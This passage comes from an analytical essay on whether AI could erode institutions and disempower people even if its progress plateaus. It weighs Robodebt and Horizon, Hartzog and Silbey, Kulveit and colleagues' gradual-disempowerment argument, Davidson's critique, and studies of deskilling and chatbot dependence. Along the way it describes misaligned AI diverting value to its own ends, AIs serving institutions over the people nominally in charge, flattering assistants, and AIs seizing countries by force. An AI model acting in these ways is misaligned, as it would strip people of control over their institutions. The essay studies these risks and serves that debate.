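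The correction took only a few months and nobody lost any benefits. But Rudge caught the errors because he knew the field well enough to find the references odd, and he was not part of any checking process that Deloitte or the department had set up. An invented reference is also about the easiest AI error to prove, because a reader can check whether the cited work exists. A slightly wrong account of how a penalty rule affects homeless jobseekers would have been much harder to spot.

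Hartzog and Silbey mention two more cases from 2025. Employees of the FDA, the American drug regulator, told reporters that its AI system Elsa made up studies and misrepresented real ones. California's bar association disclosed that it had used AI to write some questions for the exam that decides who may practise law. Neither case is on the scale of Robodebt, but both show generative AI being used by people who are supposed to check other people's work.

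### Who made the corrections

In all four older cases, the pressure for correction came mainly from outside the organisation that ran the system. Victims kept their letters and refused to accept the official account. Lawyers turned individual complaints into a claim about the whole system, journalists found other people with the same story, and legislators forced officials to produce documents. Eventually a court or parliament made a decision the organisation could not ignore.

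Courts have a mixed record here. The highest Dutch administrative court helped to ruin parents for years, and English criminal courts sent innocent sub-postmasters to prison. Watchdogs set up to catch such faults often missed them or had no power to stop them. It helped that people could complain to several independent bodies, so a failure in one did not end the matter. Even so, some sub-postmasters waited two decades to clear their names.

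We cannot infer from these four cases how often such harms are corrected, because a scheme that nobody exposed would not be on the list. If governments had run forty such systems and nobody had noticed the other thirty-six, the published record would still show four corrections out of four. The known cases also involve harm that victims could hardly miss, such as a demand for money or a criminal charge. A parent whose application went to the bottom of a pile because of a score might never learn that the score existed.

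Another reason not to rely too much on this record is that the people who corrected these systems did not depend on them. Australian judges decided whether income averaging was lawful without using it themselves, and *Computer Weekly* reported on Horizon without relying on it.

Language models could weaken this separation. Suppose a benefits office uses one to write the reasons for its decisions, a claimant uses the same model to draft an appeal, a tribunal member uses it to summarise the file, and a reporter later investigating the office uses it to search ten thousand documents. If the model tends to miss a certain kind of unfairness, all four may miss it, even if nobody wants to hide anything. This example is hypothetical. People can use different tools, and many would still read the important pages themselves. But when such harms were corrected in the past, critics had their own ways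 of finding things out.

### The argument that AI destroys institutions

The most direct argument that existing AI could wreck institutions altogether comes from Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University. In the abstract of their article, first posted in December 2025, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, law or education, which organisations like hospitals and courts put into practice. Their definition of AI includes predictive and automated decision systems as well as language models. They trace the damage to "affordances", the uses that a thing's design invites. They argue that AI invites people to hand over thinking, much as a mug invites people to lift it.

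They argue first that AI erodes expertise, whether or not its answers are correct. When the answers are good, managers replace people or stop valuing their judgment, and employees no longer pass their know-how on to their successors. When the answers are bad, someone has to spend time finding and fixing the errors, or they spread. They add that AI learns from past data, so an institution that relies on it has trouble adapting when the world changes. How much skill officials and professionals actually lose is a separate empirical question.

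Hartzog and Silbey next claim that AI short-circuits decisions. An insurer that filters medical bills with AI has built moral choices about who gets care into a program, where patients can't see them and staff no longer discuss them. The institution also loses the moments at which someone might object, because an AI system has no job to risk and no reason to challenge the people above it. Their example of such an objection is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error.

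Finally, they argue that AI isolates people. Colleagues who consult a chatbot talk less to one another, and chatbots that flatter their users make ordinary disagreement harder to bear. In a study they cite, 42% of people who received "workslop", AI-generated work that creates more work for the recipient, came to see the sender as less trustworthy. Outside work, people who turn to machines for shopping, company and advice have fewer chances to build the trust that lets them solve political problems together.

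Hartzog and Silbey predict that an institution with less expertise, fewer objections and weaker bonds can't adapt, and that people stop believing in it. They write that institutions that "struggle to change and lack social legitimacy cannot survive", and warn that without rules to limit the spread of AI, the only outcome left is "institutional dissolution".

This argument barely depends on further progress in AI. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus praises the paper but points out that its critique is about current approaches to AI, not every possible approach. A plateau would keep those approaches in use for longer, but it would not force institutions to use them in the same way. In *Scaling Laws*, an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss the case for tools designed for a particular institution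 instead of general-purpose ones. Building such tools would not require more capable AI.

### Perlman's reply

In January 2026, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, responded to Hartzog and Silbey's argument that AI destroys institutions. In his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that they seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, when real universities do not always promote free inquiry and real courts are not always accountable. He thinks they overstate some risks and neglect ways generative AI might help.

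Perlman's clearest example is access to law. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. The law professor Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He describes Perlman's position as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and reads Hartzog and Silbey as treating the threat as so catastrophic and irreversible that it calls for precaution instead.

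The four older scandals support Perlman to some extent. Robodebt continued even though human officials had legal advice that it was unlawful, and judges believed Horizon. This record casts doubt on the assumption that an institution full of people will supply enough moral courage. Also, if language models had been available in 2016, a Robodebt victim might well have asked one about the letter and learned within a minute that averaging was a dubious way to prove a debt.

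But the same record shows why the losses that Hartzog and Silbey describe would matter. The corrections needed expert lawyers, people willing to object, and victims who found one another. If AI weakened all of that, the next scandal would last longer, however bad institutions were to begin with. Horwitz thinks the question about baselines is "somewhat beside the point" because, in his view, the paper's value lies in treating institutions as social processes and not just as producers of outputs. He does have doubts about the causes, since trust in institutions and respect for their roles were falling well before generative AI. AI may be speeding up a decline that it did not start.

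### Destruction, permanent destruction or neither

Hartzog and Silbey claim that AI harms institutions "even in its most optimal deployments", which is more than their evidence supports. They have no example of an institution that AI has dissolved. Their evidence consists mostly of studies of single mechanisms, such as reduced effort among office workers, along with cases of careless use. This supports the more modest conclusion that careless and widespread use strains institutions. Showing that the strain usually destroys them would take further evidence.

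If every step of the argument were sound, it would show that many present institutions will be destroyed unless people restrict AI. It still would not show that the destruction is permanent. Hartzog and Silbey write that deploying AI gives an institution "a half-life", and the metaphor helps to show what is missing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI halves an institution's ability to function every 20 years, which means a loss of about 3.4% of the remaining ability each year. Suppose also that people restore a fraction $r$ of whatever is missing each year. The ability $q$, where 1 is full health, then settles where losses and repairs balance:

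$$0.034\,q = r\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{r}{r + 0.034}$$

If people restore 5% of an institution's lost ability each year, it settles at about 60% of its former ability. If they restore only 1%, it settles at about 23%, which might well be a disaster. It declines towards zero only if repair stops altogether. Hartzog and Silbey describe the losses at length but say much less about why repair would stop.

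They do give part of a reason, because they think AI destroys the ability to adapt, among other things. An office in which nobody objects is unlikely to repair itself. In the four scandals, though, the repairs came mostly from outside, so one organisation's failure to correct itself is not enough to prevent repair. Their case is stronger because the institutions they list (the law, universities, the press and civic life) are much the same ones that exposed and reversed Robodebt and Horizon. If all of these declined together, there might be no outside institution still able to step in. That would be a serious reason to expect slower recovery, and perhaps none for a long time.

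Even after a newspaper closes or people stop trusting a court, others might be able to found new ones, as long as they still have the freedom, the skills and some reason to try. An institution that survives in a bad form, with a legal monopoly and nobody able to challenge it, could be harder to recover from than one that has collapsed.

Hartzog and Silbey write as though recovery is possible. They recommend electoral reform, action by schools and local governments, and bans on some uses, such as facial recognition surveillance. The *Scaling Laws* interview discusses the tension between these fairly incremental remedies and their sweeping diagnosis. The remedies make sense only if people can still pass laws and enforce them against organisations that would rather keep their systems. Victims in Australia, the Netherlands, the United States and Britain eventually got their governments to do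 roughly that.

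## The gradual disempowerment argument without further AI progress

Courts and parliaments eventually sided with the victims of Robodebt and Horizon. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions respond to ordinary people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. They argue that AI could end this need and that institutions would then slowly stop serving people, until the loss of human influence was global and permanent. That would explain why repair might stop, which Hartzog and Silbey mostly left open. But institutions can do without people only if AI can do what those people did, so the explanation may not hold if AI plateaus.

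### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims, which run roughly as follows.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are at present fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems run on human labour and thought.
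3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward results that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

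People have influence over institutions that need them. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. When the British government introduced the poll tax in England and Wales in 1990, for example, it needed people to pay and officials to pursue those who didn't, and it couldn't get enough of either. Millions of people refused to pay or fell behind, and magistrates' courts couldn't get through the cases. There were also riots, and the tax helped end Margaret Thatcher's time as prime minister. Ministers announced within a year that they would replace the tax, even though there had been no general election.

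Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to the economy, the state and culture. Most people get their income from wages, and companies make what people with incomes will buy. If machines do the work, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and companies make what those owners will buy. A state that taxes those owners instead of workers has less reason to please everyone else. In culture, ideas have so far had to spread through human minds, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to lose them. That limit weakens if machines produce and pass on most of the stories and arguments.

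These changes could also reinforce one another. A company with few employees and large profits can lobby for laws that favour automation, and a government that depends on the taxes it pays may be willing to pass them. This makes it hard to rely on one system to correct the problems in another. For example, the state could redistribute income, but it may no longer have a reason to.

### What oil states show

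The closest real cases are rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from oil or other natural resources instead of taxes on their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues use them to suggest how a state might behave if it depended less on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to a future in which AI has put most people out of work, so governments would get most of their revenue from AI capital and lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper recommends taxing AI before then, while governments still have a reason to act.

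It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and provide many public services, though their citizens lack the power to vote out their rulers. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, but it already had a strong parliament and a free press when companies found the oil in 1969. Accountable institutions can apparently survive this kind of income for at least half a century if they are established before it arrives.

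Rentier states still need people to run the oil wells and hospitals, even if many of those workers are foreigners, and to guard the palace. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A ruler with nothing to fear from his subjects would have had little reason to do this. Oil states are therefore evidence about governments that need their citizens less, but there is no known example of a government that doesn't need them at all.

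Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but control a shrinking share of wealth and decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need to live. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share of income that people control falls from 100% to 20%. People have twice as much to spend as before, but they no longer control four-fifths of all spending. If the organisations that control that spending then outbid people for land and energy, relative disempowerment could become absolute.

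Relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, since Sienicki and Sienicki don't require people to be poor for an outcome to count as one. But a scenario in which people lose relative power and still live comfortably requires an economic boom. Tool-level systems would probably make work more productive, but they are unlikely to multiply output by ten, since a person still has to approve or act on whatever they produce. At a replacement-level plateau, companies could keep building hardware and running more copies, so the economy could grow enormously even if no copy ever got better.

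### How capable the machines have to be

In their executive summary, Kulveit and colleagues attribute people's loss of influence mainly to machines that outcompete them almost everywhere. The lay summary of their conference paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, mentions economic labour, decision making, artistic creation and even companionship. Their conclusion might seem to cover narrower systems too, such as a benefits office's scoring model, because it says people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance and without AI systems acting as agents to bring it about.

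The two statements are consistent because one is about how AI develops and the other is about how capable it becomes. The argument doesn't require sudden progress or a system that seeks power, but it does require that AI eventually be able to replace almost everyone. A plateau below that level removes what Kulveit and colleagues call the central cause.

Others who use the scenario assume at least as much AI progress. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* presents it as the default "as AI becomes AGI becomes ASI", meaning as AI matches people in general and then far surpasses them. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes a world around 2049 that already has human-level AI. Elections continue, but representatives ratify what algorithms recommend, and over thirty years politics becomes impossible for people to follow.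 Representatives could ratify a tool-level system's recommendations just as lazily. But people could still understand the policies if they made the effort, so a determined opposition would have a basis for challenging them.

Many people expect AI to stay limited, a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the "replacement doctrine". They expect AI to take over existing roles, doing the same work faster and more cheaply, without causing a catastrophe or making concepts like labour and capital irrelevant. People would remain part of the economy, "if only as consumers". But someone who takes part only as a consumer needs an income from somewhere, and whoever provides it has considerable power over them.

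One route to disempowerment requires only AI that assists people. *Who's in Charge* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If such teams are more efficient but their output reflects slightly different values, important work could drift away from what people care about. For example, reporters with AI assistants might each publish twelve articles a day, all a little more alarming than what they would have written alone. If newspapers without assistants then went out of business, the news as a whole would become more alarming, even though a person signed every article. The reporters would have lost some control over the content, but they would keep their bargaining power because the newspaper still couldn't publish without them.

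An institution can also dismiss people it still needs. A company that replaces good staff with a bad program may lose customers to a rival, but a tax authority that does the same has no rival and could carry on for years. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires that the institution work well enough without people that it never has to ask them back. If it has to, they can demand a lot in return, provided they still know how to do the work.

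The table shows how each of the six claims fares at the three levels.

| Claim | Tool level | Agent level | Replacement level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social systems serve people fairly well today | Holds in part | Holds in part | Holds in part |
| They do so partly because they need people | Holds | Holds, but the need is for fewer people | Was true before the plateau, but little need remains |
| AI ends that need | Fails | Weakens, since some human work remains essential | Holds for almost all work |
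| AI pursues harmful rewards more effectively | Holds for narrow goals, such as clicks | Holds for longer tasks too | Holds |
| Drift in one system worsens the others | Weakens, because people in each system can interrupt it | Weakens less | Holds |
| People permanently lose their influence | Fails without some further cause | Doesn't follow, though power may narrow | Plausible, though a few people may keep power |

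The claim about harmful rewards needs the least capable AI. A video site's recommendation system can learn that angry people keep watching without understanding politics. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes much further, claiming that such systems have already radicalised politics, shifted election results and eroded trust in institutions within about a decade. It describes a spiral that starts in culture, with distorted values leading to bad politics and then to bad regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI. But the only work it cites for the political effects dates from 2014, before most of the elections in dispute, and researchers still disagree about how large those effects were.

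Even if the effects were large, people could interrupt the spiral at any point. Australia banned social media accounts for children under 16 from December 2025, after parents and politicians decided that the platforms were doing harm. Whether or not the ban works well, it shows that a government can restrict a technology that has influenced its voters' opinions for years.

At an agent-level plateau, workers' bargaining power depends heavily on which tasks people still do. Suppose a job has ten necessary steps and agents can do nine. If the people who do the tenth walk out, the job can't be finished. Automating 90% of the work therefore concentrates the power to disrupt it in the few people who do the tenth step, while everyone who did the other nine loses that power. As a society automated more work in this way, most people would lose their bargaining power well before human work stopped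 mattering.

### A tax authority at each level

A tax authority with 20,000 staff might get 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. At a tool-level plateau, programs pick out suspicious returns and draft letters, but the authority still needs its staff to approve decisions, employers to report wages and pass on the tax, and judges to rule on disputes. Above all, it needs people to earn wages it can tax. If a third of wage earners stopped paying, revenue would fall by 20%.

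Even AI used only as a tool already weakens resistance that works by creating paperwork, though not resistance that works by withholding labour or money. Poll tax protesters were effective partly because they swamped the officials and courts that had to process them. An authority with drafting programs could prepare a million summonses in a week, although magistrates would still have to hear the cases. Robodebt showed how cheaply a simple program can send out demands.

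At an agent-level plateau, the authority might keep 4,000 people. Agents would assess ordinary returns, answer questions and tell banks to deduct what people owe. The remaining staff would deal with disputes, complicated companies and faults in the agents' work. As in the benefits office, a strike would take a while to do damage. Each employee would matter more than a clerk did in the old authority, but the government would have fewer people to win over. If it wanted to collect an unjust tax, it could pay 4,000 people generously to help, which it could not afford to do for half the country.

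At a replacement-level plateau, the authority may need no human staff. Fifty companies might own most of the machines and pay most of the tax, with taxes on wages bringing in only 3% of revenue. If a third of wage earners then refused to pay, the authority would lose 1% of its revenue. It would still need the cooperation of the companies' owners, whoever controls the power supply and data centres, and whoever commands the police and army, which might also be largely automated. If AI could replace only work done on a computer, the authority would also need the cooperation of electricians, builders and guards.

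This authority might still treat people well if its minister is decent or enjoys being popular. But people would have to rely on those motives, because they would no longer have any practical way to penalize bad treatment.

### Would anyone stay in charge?

The fifty owners in this example still have plenty of power. Tom Davidson, who researches AI risk, makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he published after spending a couple of days with Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He argues that the most convincing versions of their story either depend on misaligned AI, which pursues something other than what its users want, or end with power concentrated in a few people. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though the technical problem of alignment is solved, but guesses that they are about ten times less likely than an extreme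 concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

On the economy, Davidson argues that income from capital still goes to somebody. If AIs earn no wages, the income they generate goes to their owners, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition between them may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. On the state, he agrees that leaders would have less incentive to care about citizens whose work has no value. But he asks why a few dozen political and business leaders, with truthful AI advisers, would compete so fiercely that they all lost control themselves.

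Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that formal power need not remain real power. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from customs bodies of the thirteenth century, when the king had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the proceeds. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has practically no say in what they collect or how the government spends it. Kulveit expects AI systems in institutions to serve the institution's interests rather than the human nominally at its head. He adds that the people in charge of large states and companies are often more like servants of the organisation than its masters.

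Kulveit also doubts that wealth protects people from cultural influence. He says anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than their owners. Davidson answers that people would own the AIs that produce culture, and asks why leaders who saw a government system starting to ignore them wouldn't simply change its goals.

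The example of the king doesn't entirely fit because, as another commenter points out, English kings did not lose their power gently. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne after he defied Parliament. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who resisted, including Louis XVI in France. On this reading, the closest parallel would be AIs that seize some countries by force while other countries surrender. The commenter allows that persuasion mattered too, since kings and aristocrats read arguments for popular government and some were sincerely convinced.

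For plateaued AI, it matters more where the king's power went. It went to Parliament, ministers and eventually voters, who wanted it and used it, whereas a scoring model has no aims. At tool level, a minister's power could become empty without passing to other people only if everyone just followed procedure. The minister would sign what the staff recommend, the staff would follow the score, and the supplier would maintain the software to a specification that nobody has read for years. This can happen, and the resulting decisions may be terrible. But if the minister then gave an unusual order, any opposition would have to come not from the software but from people who benefit from the arrangement, such as the supplier or a department that doesn't want the extra work.

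A plateau also removes some of the help Davidson expects. He thinks mild misalignment might not last, because millions of superintelligent systems could work on fixing it for years while its effects were still unfolding. He also expects truthful AI to warn leaders and help them coordinate. If AI never gets that good, people have to find and fix the faults themselves, perhaps with modest help from AI, and a mildly misaligned system could stay in use for decades.

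Davidson constructs the strongest version of the argument he can. In it, around 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell flattering assistants. People come to dislike truthful ones, and ideologies that justify handing over more control become popular. He finds this scenario more convincing than he expected, though still not likely. Much of it could happen with the language models of 2026, which can already flatter people, but the ending requires superintelligent AIs. People must use them to compete, and these AIs divert more than 99% of the value to their own ends.

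In the same comments, one of Kulveit's co-authors explains why losing wages matters even to people with savings. A worker robbed of their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Most people at a tool-level plateau, and many at an agent-level plateau, would be in the worker's position. They could lose a great deal through bad policy or theft and still have their labor to sell. At replacement level, people would depend on property rights and public payments, and therefore on a state that no longer needed them.

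Davidson seems right that if AI stopped improving at agent level, power would most likely go to the owners, officials and specialists whom institutions still need. That isn't very reassuring, because AI that pursues exactly what its owners want could support a permanent dictatorship. But the dictatorship would need rulers who set out to keep power and found ways to do so. Institutional erosion might help them, but it doesn't explain how they would keep power permanently.

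### Whether people could vote to change course

Some readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* object that if people can see they are losing influence, they can vote for a government that will stop it, and shareholders can do much the same in companies. Because the process is gradual, they should have many chances to do so. Davidson similarly suggests that people will understand the problem better once it begins to appear, and that much of the work on it can wait until then.

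Others reply that even without AI, voting is less powerful than this suggests. In a liberal democracy, a majority can't reliably make the government shut down a particular data centre, because owners have legal protections and the process takes time. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* cites a 2014 study in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy issues from 1981 to 2002. They concluded that when a majority disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, it generally lost. Even large majorities that wanted a change usually failed to get it, because the political system favours the status quo.

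Other political scientists dispute how much this shows, partly because richer and poorer Americans agree on most issues. But the advantage of the existing policy is directly relevant to AI, because it helps people who want to keep AI out of an office only until the office adopts it. Ten years later, AI is the existing arrangement, and the advantage helps people who want to keep it. Voters may therefore have a much better chance of preventing a bad use of AI than of ending it.

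The essay uses Gilens and Page to question Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that social systems start out fairly well aligned. If the essay is right, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and are in a weaker position to defend it. Gilens and Page's finding is also awkward for the whole argument, because American institutions needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers throughout those two decades. If majorities still tended to lose, an institution's need for people doesn't give them much influence over ordinary policy. That need may do more to prevent extreme mistreatment, as with the poll tax, than to make government follow public opinion.

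Voters also need a government that can carry out what they voted for. In the tool-level tax authority, a new government could order the staff to stop using the scores, and they could comply. In the agent-level authority, the government would need time and money to hire and train people, but voters would still have leverage because the economy would depend on their work. At replacement level, a government might win an election on a promise to restore human control and then need the machines, or their owners, to carry it out. If the owners refused, voters could no longer pressure them by threatening to stop working.

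### Conflict and organised resistance

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) that the gradual scenarios contain only positive feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same, and leave out negative feedback, in which people notice a change, dislike it and resist it. He thinks this makes people into passive onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolution, but he says they treat it only in passing and assume that AI-enhanced security forces would prevent it.

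Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He also points to recent resistance to AI, including hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt training data. He thinks workers threatened by AI may organise better than those of the past because many are highly skilled.

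The historical examples show that people resist, but they are poor evidence that resistance works. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and courts transported hundreds of people to Australia after the Swing Riots. Neither revolt got rid of the machines. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived, and he uses history to show recurring patterns, not to predict the outcome.

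His example of the American screenwriters' strike of 2023 is more encouraging. The writers demanded rules on AI and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use it. They succeeded partly because studios couldn't make films and television programmes of the usual quality without them. If AI could have written equally good scripts, the strike would have cost the studios much less. The example supports both Jedlička's claim that people can redirect a technology and Kulveit and colleagues' claim that their power to do so comes from their work being needed. At a tool- or agent-level plateau, many groups would still be in the writers' position.

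Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. He therefore doubts that AI will spread as uniformly as a "global and permanent" loss would require. Even a few exceptions would matter, because they could later help other places recover.

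Kulveit and colleagues could answer that countries that refuse AI will be outcompeted, but this answer is weaker if AI plateaus at a low level. Suppose tool-level AI makes an economy 10% more productive. A country that refuses it will be a little poorer than its neighbours, as many comfortable countries already are. If replacement-level AI multiplies output by ten, a country that refuses it may be unable to defend itself or keep its young people from leaving.

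A plateau would also give people more time to resist. Lawyers and journalists took years to get Robodebt and Horizon corrected, and in both cases the technology hardly changed while they worked. If AI keeps improving, an inquiry may report on a system that an agency has already replaced with something harder to understand. After a plateau, regulators can learn how the systems fail, unions can negotiate over tools that will still exist when the contract begins, and one country can copy another's successful rules.

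But a plateau could weaken the motive to resist. Jedlička calls a sudden change in society a "social singularity" if people bring it about because they expect superhuman AI, whether or not it ever arrives. Fear of what is coming could lead them to restrict AI well before it can replace them. Once progress has visibly stopped, much of that fear may fade. A benefits system that gets slightly worse each year is unlikely to provoke a protest as drastic as a hunger strike, and officials can say the technology is old and familiar.

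Jedlička does not claim that resistance will succeed. He writes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades, or even set a society's path permanently. He thinks disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out. He also warns against survivorship bias, since the societies that survived to write about earlier technological traps are the ones that escaped them.

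On balance, a plateau at tool or agent level strengthens his critique. People would have more time to respond, and institutions would still depend on enough of them that a strike or a refusal would hurt. At replacement level, extra time helps much less, because a strike would not hurt the government even decades later. Even at the lower levels, time helps only if people can still manage without AI.

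## Lost skills and entrenched beliefs: how dependence can resist reversal

A benefits office can switch off its scoring model at any time, but whether it can still process claims the next day depends on how its staff, files and rules have changed since it bought the model.

### How a passive tool becomes hard to remove

Suppose that 100 caseworkers know how to assess a whole claim when the office buys its scoring model and drafting assistant. Those who stay get rusty because they now read summaries, and the people who replace those who leave never learn the skill. Even if nobody who stays forgets anything, losing 7% of the remaining original caseworkers each year would leave 48 after ten years, 23 after twenty and 11 after thirty.

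The office also reorganises itself around the tools. The old claim form had a box where people could explain gaps in their income. The model doesn't use this information, so managers remove the box, and after a few years the files no longer contain what a human assessor would want to know. The staff manual now explains how to respond to a score. Parliament sees that decisions take two days and shortens the legal deadline from six weeks to one. These changes are reasonable while the tools work, but they all make it harder to return to human assessment.

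Once the people who could tell a bad score from a good one have retired, their colleagues can still compare this year's scores with last year's, but that won't reveal an error that was there from the start. Managers may then keep a bad tool because nobody can show that it is bad.

Not every lost skill matters in this way. *Who's in Charge* gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. They can still see the world accurately and act on their own values, so the paper doesn't count them as disempowered. For an institution, the important skills are those people need to judge the tool or work without it.

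### What experiments show about lost skills

Some of the best evidence on whether professionals lose skills comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which using the software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

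In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined how 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI after getting used to it, using data from 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they used AI for only some patients, and they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies done without it.

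That is a fall of about a fifth, which is alarming for such a short period. But the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to AI at random, so the patients may have differed. The clinics also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired. Sánchez concludes that evidence of this kind doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

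A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last.

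The Norwegian figures are consistent with a moderate decline among experienced doctors, but a decline as large as the Polish one would fall just outside the margin of error. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. It is still unclear whether a few months of AI assistance weakens this skill at all.

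The studies also can't show what happens to people who never learn to work without AI. Even the "inexperienced" Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Experiments with students come a little closer to showing this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial that Bastani and colleagues ran with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but when they later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it.

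A second version of the tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, avoided the decline. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, the two versions differed only in their instructions and guardrails, so any organisation could make the same change. Schools and offices could therefore reduce this kind of harm even if AI plateaus.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with a simulated AI they could ask for help, then alone again. Participants asked for help more often when the penalty for asking was smaller, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. The experimenters set the penalty, but participants chose whether to ask, so part of the gap may come from differences between those who asked and those who didn't. The experiment also measured short-term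 learning of puzzles, which is very different from learning a profession.

Two people can produce equally good work with AI even though only one of them has learned anything. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice website that doesn't police the use of AI, from 2018 to 2025, and checked who reached two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to practise better and excluding those who have it solve the practice problems for them. An office could test its own staff in the same way, but only if someone there still had the skill to mark the test.

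All of these studies measured individuals, mostly on tasks where researchers could tell whether the person had succeeded. An institution can lose an ability when the people who have it retire, even if none of its staff forget anything. It can also keep the ability while most staff lose theirs, for instance by maintaining a small team that handles whole claims without AI. None of the experiments shows how often either happens.

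### Dependence in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge* studies how people use AI outside experiments. Its researchers, two of them from Anthropic, had Claude models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values.

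Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). Some users sent messages that the AI had written for them and regretted it almost at once. People in the most dependent group asked whether to shower or eat first.

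Users also rated the conversations with moderate or severe risks more positively than average. If companies can no longer compete by making their models more capable, they may have a stronger incentive to make them agreeable, and this finding suggests that users would not punish them for it. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, the share with such risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why.

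We can learn very little about institutions from these results. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone became more dependent or lost a skill over time. They also studied consumer accounts, not the systems that courts or tax authorities use. Even if the overall rate is low, a few conversations could matter a lot, such as those in which a minister asks a chatbot what to think about every bill. The researchers distinguish the individual problems they measure from the more permanent and structural loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

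### A model in which relearning almost stops

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, go well beyond these findings. They propose a mathematical model in which people can lose a skill so thoroughly that they are practically unable to get it back. It consists of two equations:

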